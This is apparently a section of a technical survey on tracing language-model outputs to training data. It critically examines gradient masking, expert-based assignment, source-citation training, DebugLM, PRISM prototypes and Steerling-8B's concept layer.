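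They tested this on a small language model trained on children's stories, reserving some neurons for stories that mention trees or forests. When they labeled only some of these stories, deleting the reserved neurons reduced the model's ability on such stories more than training without the labeled ones did. A version with a separate DEMix expert failed unless every relevant story was labeled, because the ordinary expert learned from the unlabeled ones.

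Cloud and colleagues call the effect absorption. Once the reserved neurons help the model predict stories about forests, they also help with unlabeled forest stories, which leaves less for the rest of the model to learn. This is useful for removing a dangerous ability but makes attribution less accurate. If a developer reserved neurons for one publisher's articles about Australia, those neurons might also absorb what the model learned from other publishers' articles on the subject. Deleting the neurons to measure the first publisher's influence would then overstate it.

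Deletion can also damage the rest of the model. In a 0.7-billion-parameter model, Cloud and colleagues reserved neurons for 20 words related to virology. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology texts and by 1.94 on general web text. The remaining increase was larger for biology (0.18 against 0.03) only after they briefly trained the model on general text to repair it and then retrained it on two biology examples. The increase in loss immediately after deletion would have been a poor measure of what the model learned from the virology text.

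Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, describe a stricter version called selective gradient masking. To isolate biology in a model trained on Wikipedia, for example, they treat three groups of text differently:

| Text | Reserved parameters during prediction | Parameters the text updates |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as biology | Active | Reserved only |
| Labeled as other subjects | Switched off | All others |
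| Uncertain | Active | All |

If every text belonged to one of the first two groups, the ordinary parameters would receive no gradient that depended on biology text. Leaving aside details of the optimizer, deleting the reserved parameters would then leave the model that training without biology text would have produced. The uncertain group breaks this separation because its texts update the ordinary parameters while the reserved ones are active, so what the reserved parameters learned from biology affects those updates.

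Shilov and colleagues measured the leakage in models trained on English and Spanish stories, with some parameters reserved for Spanish. Leakage from unlabeled Spanish stories into the ordinary parameters fell consistently as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. This is encouraging, but commercial models are far larger, and the trend may not continue at their size.

In the Wikipedia experiment, the model had 254 million parameters. After the reserved parameters were deleted, it needed 92 million tokens of biology text to relearn the subject to the level of an ordinary model. A model trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment needed the same amount, while a model whose biology knowledge had been suppressed after training needed only 13 million. This is good evidence that little biology knowledge remained outside the reserved parameters. The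 method slowed learning of general knowledge by about 6%.

In 2025, Ghosal and colleagues proposed memorization sinks, which apply a similar idea to single examples. Shilov and colleagues describe the method as confining the memorization of specific examples within the feed-forward layers. This could make it possible to trace outputs to units smaller than a whole source, although facts repeated across many documents would still not belong to any one of them.

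### Assigning single records and prompts

Dm, Le-Duc and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, assign every private record to one existing expert in a chosen layer. Published in September 2026, the method fine-tunes models under differential privacy, a guarantee that adding or removing one record barely changes the probability of any training outcome. The owner of record x is the expert with the largest total gate weight over its tokens:

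owner(x) = the expert e with the largest Σₜ gₑ(x, t)

If expert 3 has a total of 5.1 on a patient's record and expert 8 has 4.2, expert 3 becomes the record's owner. Expert 8 still helps to process the record, but only expert 3 receives the record's gradient in that layer. The router stays frozen, so the assignment never changes. Since no record belongs to two experts, training all the experts in the layer weakens privacy no more than training one.

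This gives a much finer link than FlexOlmo's, but a weaker one. The shared parameters also train on every record, so deleting expert 3 would not remove the patient's data, but it would remove what the expert had learned from other records and from its original training. The privacy guarantee also makes attribution harder, because it limits how much any single record can affect the model. An auditor could learn which expert a record updated directly, but should expect to find little trace of the record in that expert.

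InfLens, a method from November 2026, assigns training prompts by position instead. Lovett, Lim and Vosoughi (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Data Allocation for Expert Specialization and Routing*, place each prompt in a space whose seven axes describe properties such as harmfulness and privacy risk. Each expert is a small trainable addition to a fixed language model and has its own position in this space. Expert i's share of a prompt at position b is

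Gᵢ = f(xᵢ, b) / Σⱼ f(xⱼ, b)

where xᵢ is the expert's position and f falls with distance. If f is exp(−d²/2), two experts at distances 1 and 2 get shares of 0.82 and 0.18. The shares determine how strongly each expert trains on the prompt and which expert handles similar prompts later. In one version, the expert with the largest share had the lowest loss on about 90% of test prompts, compared with about 15% when the researchers shuffled the shares among prompts.

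Because the routing rule is known, Lovett and colleagues could trace harmful behavior to one expert and retrain only that one. The success rate of attacks from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 51% to 2%, and the model still followed ordinary instructions.

The repair shows that changing this expert is enough to change the behavior, but, as with edited facts, it does not show where the behavior came from. The underlying language model may already have answered harmful requests, and most prompts contribute to several experts when training uses the full shares. To find out whether particular training prompts were responsible, researchers would have to retrain the expert from its starting point without them.

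## Training a model to expose its sources

A developer can measure a source's effect in a model with source-specific experts, such as FlexOlmo, by deleting that source's expert. This requires dividing the data among experts before training. Other designs share parameters across sources. Some of these train the model to name the source of an answer, and others split each prediction into parts that people can inspect.

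### Citing documents from memory

In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) used two stages of training to teach an existing model to cite its training documents. They first trained it further on documents that each contained an identifier. They then fine-tuned it to answer questions about some of these documents and add the right identifier, and tested it on questions about the remaining documents.

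The 100,000 documents stated facts about invented people in fixed sentence patterns, and each fact appeared in only one document. Each document's identifier joined the first three letters of the last names in it, as in "bro-goo-aus-joh". The name in a question therefore narrowed down the possible documents but was not enough to identify the right one, because people shared last names and one person's facts were usually in different documents.

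Citation quality depended on small details of training. Developers usually pack several documents into one training sequence, but citations became much worse when the model could attend across documents, because it linked identifiers to facts from neighboring documents. Training on copies of each document with the sentences shuffled improved citations.

Citing real documents is harder. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used titles to identify Wikipedia pages, other web pages, scientific papers and newly invented documents. When they simply added the title to the text, a 7-billion-parameter model cited the right document only 2.4% of the time on both the papers and the invented documents. They then had language models write practice questions. Some were about the facts in a document identified by its title, and others required an answer that combined several documents and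 cited each one. Precision rose to 32.6% on the papers and 24.4% on the invented documents. The practice text was seven times as long as the original documents, and in a separate test precision was still rising when it was 16 times as long.

Some correct citations are guesses. A model that answers "Canberra" can cite a Wikipedia article called "Canberra" without remembering the article, and on Wikipedia questions the model reached 20% precision without training on the titled documents. To check for guessing, Huang and colleagues ranked all 6,822 titles of the invented documents by their similarity to each question and answer. A version of the model trained only on these documents reached 56% precision when the right title was among the closest and 40% when hundreds of others were closer, so it had evidently learned real links between facts and titles.

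A correct citation from memory doesn't show that the answer came from the cited document. As with citations of retrieved passages, it may show only that the document supports the answer. Training on the invented documents raised answer accuracy from 24.2% to 31.9%, so the model may have gotten many answers right without relying on those documents.

### Naming a dataset

DebugLM, from March 2026, names a whole dataset instead of a document. Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEBUGLM*, train on two versions of every example. In the plain version, the model reads the question and learns to produce the answer. In the other, a special token before the question requests the source, and the model learns to produce the answer followed by the dataset's tag. The total loss is

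L = L_plain + β L_tag

L_tag is the loss on the version with the tag, and β sets its weight. Users who don't add the special token get an ordinary answer.

Mo and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and Qwen-3-8B on five datasets: questions about fictional authors, medical advice, common misconceptions, unsafe requests, and multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge. Both models gave the right tag for about 96% of test questions left out of training. A finer version had 199 tags for individual fictional authors.

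Llama took 1.46 seconds on average to give an answer with tags, compared with 0.95 for an ordinary answer. Its score on the MMLU exam fell from 58.6 to 52.1, and Qwen's fell from 70.1 to 68.7. The higher scores are from the models before fine-tuning, so the datasets themselves may have caused part of the drop.

### Influence or recognition

A tag counts as correct if it names the dataset that the test question came from. The model never trained on that question, so the score measures how well it recognizes the kind of question or answer. A separate 1-billion-parameter classifier that read only the answers scored slightly higher, with 98% for Llama and 99% for Qwen.

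Mo and colleagues argue that DebugLM does more than recognize style. They turned two of the datasets into two-way multiple-choice questions, so that each answer was a single letter. DebugLM still named the source reliably, while methods that used only the answer did much worse. But DebugLM also had the question, which usually reveals the subject, so a fair comparison would give those methods the question too. DebugLM also scored 100% on reworded questions about fictional authors, but only one of the five datasets was about fictional authors, so the subject alone could have identified the source.

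A correct tag does not establish that the tagged dataset influenced the answer, and the hazardous-knowledge questions are the clearest example. Qwen answered 77.1% of them correctly before any of this training and 78.2% afterward, so it must have learned most of what it needed earlier. DebugLM still attributed every answer to the hazardous-knowledge dataset.

A test with questions that combined two sources supports the same conclusion. Both correct tags appeared somewhere in ten sampled answers for 99.6% of the questions, but Llama's answers were right only about 30% of the time. The scoring rule also did not penalize extra, wrong tags.

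To test whether a model remembers where it read a fact or infers the source from topic and wording, a researcher could invent a few thousand facts, write them all in the same style and assign each at random to one of two sources. Topic and wording would then not reveal the source, so correct tags would have to come from memory. Khalifa and colleagues' invented biographies come close to this design. Showing that a source influenced an output would still require retraining the model without that source.

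DebugLM can also refuse to answer questions associated with a dataset when a developer puts that dataset's tag in the prompt. The model is trained to refuse, and what it learned from the dataset remains in its weights.

### Building a prediction from prototypes

PRISM, from July 2026, changes the last step of the calculation instead of asking the model for a source. Ley and colleagues keep the ordinary transformer but add a set of learned vectors called prototypes. For each token, the model computes the cosine similarity between the final hidden state z and every prototype, sets negative values to zero and keeps the k largest. These similarities aᵢ are the weights with which the prototypes pᵢ rebuild the hidden state, and the residual r is whatever they miss:

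z = Σ aᵢ pᵢ + r

The model's output matrix W turns a hidden state into a score for every word in the vocabulary. Because this step is linear, the scores split in the same way:

Wz = Σ aᵢ (W pᵢ) + W r

Suppose z is (3, 4), and two prototypes are active. One is (4, 0) and tends to be active before the names of large cities. The other is (0, 4) and is active before seats of government. Their similarities to z are 0.6 and 0.8, so together they rebuild (2.4, 3.2) and leave a residual of (0.6, 0.8). With the same output vectors as in the earlier example, (0.5, 1) for "Canberra" and (1, 0) for "Sydney", the scores are:

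| Part | "Canberra" | "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|
| Large cities | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Seats of government | 3.2 | 0 |
| Residual | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Total | 5.5 | 3.0 |

The split is exact, but it doesn't explain how the earlier layers arrived at this hidden state.

Two extra terms in the training loss connect the prototypes to training text. One pulls each prototype toward the most similar hidden state in the batch, and the other pulls each hidden state toward its most similar prototype. A researcher can then look up the training passages that activate a prototype most. In a model with 16,384 prototypes, one was active on phrases such as "cultivates in each student a sense of" and favored "purpose", "belonging" and "ownership".

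Ley and colleagues trained models with 130 million to 1.6 billion parameters. The models' average scores over seven benchmarks matched those of dense models trained on the same text or were within 2.5 percentage points of them. On one collection of text, the largest model scored about the same as its dense counterpart. On another, it needed 50 billion training tokens to reach the score the dense model reached with 10 billion.

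### What the residual can and cannot reveal

If the residual supplies most of a word's score, neither the prototypes nor the training passages attached to them explain the prediction. Ley and colleagues measured how much the residual matters in a 124-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. Removing the prototypes' contribution raised the loss by 8.08, and removing the residual raised it by 0.64. The predictions clearly depend mostly on the prototypes, but a rise of 0.64 still makes perplexity about 1.9 times as high. Allowing 64 active prototypes instead of 16 cut that rise to 0.20 but made the explanation for every word longer.

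A small residual doesn't guarantee that the prototypes represent training text. When Ley and colleagues left out the two terms that tie prototypes to hidden states, the residual stayed about the same size, but the average similarity between a prototype and its closest hidden state fell from 0.99 to 0.18.

### Faster attribution, checked against another estimate

PRISM also ranks training passages with an influence function that considers only the prototypes. A training token contributes only through the prototypes that were active on it, so the system can store a short record for each token and compare it with any later question. On the children's stories, this was 470 times faster than EK-FAC, but only about twice as fast when the records were not prepared in advance.

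Ley and colleagues compared the resulting rankings with EK-FAC's for five pieces of text and found substantial overlap. They describe EK-FAC as a strong reference but not ground truth, and leave retraining tests to future work. In the fine-tuning experiments discussed earlier, EK-FAC predicted the results of retraining only moderately well at best, so agreement with it is weak evidence of actual influence.

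The method also holds the rest of the network fixed. Training on a page about Canberra might lead the earlier layers to produce a hidden state near the prototype for seats of government, while barely moving the prototype itself. The page's score could then be low even though it influenced the answer. A model of 124 million parameters is small enough to retrain without the highest-ranked stories, which would test the rankings.

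To test the prototypes' effect on the output, Ley and colleagues reversed the contribution of 86 prototypes that favored sexual vocabulary. Across 50,000 pairs of generated texts, the average rating for sexual content fell from 0.67 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 2, with no loss in text quality. This shows that the prototypes affect what the model writes, which follows fairly directly from their place in the sum, but it doesn't show which training passages produced them.

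### Steerling-8B's concept layer

Steerling-8B applies a similar idea to a larger model, with named units. Guide Labs announced it in February 2026 in *Steerling-8B* and described it fully in June in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Guide Labs sells this approach and co-wrote the PRISM paper, so the two projects are not independent evidence for it.

The model has 8 billion parameters, trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, and writes by filling in masked tokens one block at a time. Before the output step, it splits the hidden state h into three parts:

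h = k + u + ε

The first part, k, is a weighted sum of about 33,000 learned vectors for named concepts. The second, u, is a similar sum over about 100,000 concepts that the model found without labels. The third, ε, is the residual, defined as whatever k and u leave over. The three parts therefore always add up to the original hidden state, and the layer changes a prediction only when someone edits one of them. Scores for words also split into three parts.

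The names come from a separate process. A language model tagged 44 million short passages, and Guide Labs grouped the tags into concepts and trained a classifier to label the full training text. The labels say that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage but not where. If kₜ is the concept's predicted activation at token t, the model's predicted probability that the passage contains it is

1 − Π (1 − kₜ)

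Two tokens with an activation of 0.5 each give 0.75. Training compares this number with the label.

Guide Labs reports that the concepts account for 87.6% of the size of the word scores, and the residual for the rest. The 87.6% includes the unlabeled concepts, which Guide Labs trained to reconstruct whatever the named ones miss, so it can't show that named concepts drive most predictions.

### Retrieving similar training documents

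To match a passage written by Steerling to training text, the system averages the model's internal vectors over the passage. A small network converts the result into the format of a separate embedding model, and a search returns the closest of about 11 billion training passages. In a test with passages taken from the index itself, the search returned the right passage in its top ten results 96.8% of the time. This is a good test of the search, but it doesn't measure whether the retrieved passages influenced the model's output.

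Guide Labs has described these results inconsistently. Its February announcement says that Steerling can trace an output to the training data that "drove" it, and its March post, *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), refers to documents that "shaped" it. The June report says that the method measures similarity and that Guide Labs does not claim training influence. Guide Labs' evidence supports only the claim of similarity. One example in the March post pairs a generated proof that the square root of 2 is irrational with a page about disproving statements by counterexample. The page is related, but nothing indicates that the model would have written a different proof without it.

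The June report also defines the search as a comparison using the model's own internal representation, but the index holds another model's vectors. A high score therefore partly reflects what that other model and the converting network treat as similar.

### Whether the labels describe what drives the output

Critics of Steerling-8B object that training a layer to look interpretable may produce labels that no longer describe what determines the output. The training loss rewards activations that match the labels, but it also rewards any activations that help predict the next word. Tiny differences across thousands of activations could encode a next word such as "Canberra" while every label still looked right.

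Guide Labs acknowledges this problem, called concept leakage, and gives the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender. To reduce leakage, it replaces the predicted activations of named concepts with the true labels during training, always at first and less often later. As the replacements become less frequent, training again encourages leakage.

The strongest form of the objection is that the named concepts might have no causal effect at all. This is unlikely for the last step, since the activations enter the word scores directly. The March post also reports that editing concepts cut the success rate of harmful requests from 80% to 29%. But that intervention included copying the whole pattern of activations from a refusal, which can work even if the individual labels are wrong.

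There is some evidence that the labels are accurate, as a language model gave an average rating of 3.77 out of 5 for how well each concept's name matches the words it promotes. These ratings cover only a concept's direct effect on words and don't show why the concept was active. For example, a concept for capital cities might be active only because earlier layers had already selected "Canberra". PRISM's prototypes have the same limitation.

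Several causal tests would help answer the critics:

- **Replace activations with labels.** Feed the finished model the true yes-or-no labels for new text instead of its own activations. If predictions become much worse than before, the exact values carried information that the labels leave out.
- **Keep only the named concepts.** Remove the unlabeled concepts and the residual together. Guide Labs reports that removing the residual alone has little effect on several benchmarks, but the unlabeled concepts could be doing much of the work.
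- **Scramble the labels.** Train a small model with the concept labels shuffled among passages. If its concepts account for just as much of the word scores, that measure says nothing about whether the names are right.
- **Edit the text and the concept separately.** Change a question from Australia's capital to its largest city, and record how the activations and the answer change. Then restore only the activation for capital cities. If the concept does what its name says, this should bring back part of the preference for "Canberra", and restoring an equally active but unrelated concept should not.

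None of these tests would connect an output to a training document. To do that, researchers would have to retrain the model from a checkpoint without the retrieved passages and their close copies, then compare it with one retrained without other passages on the same subject.
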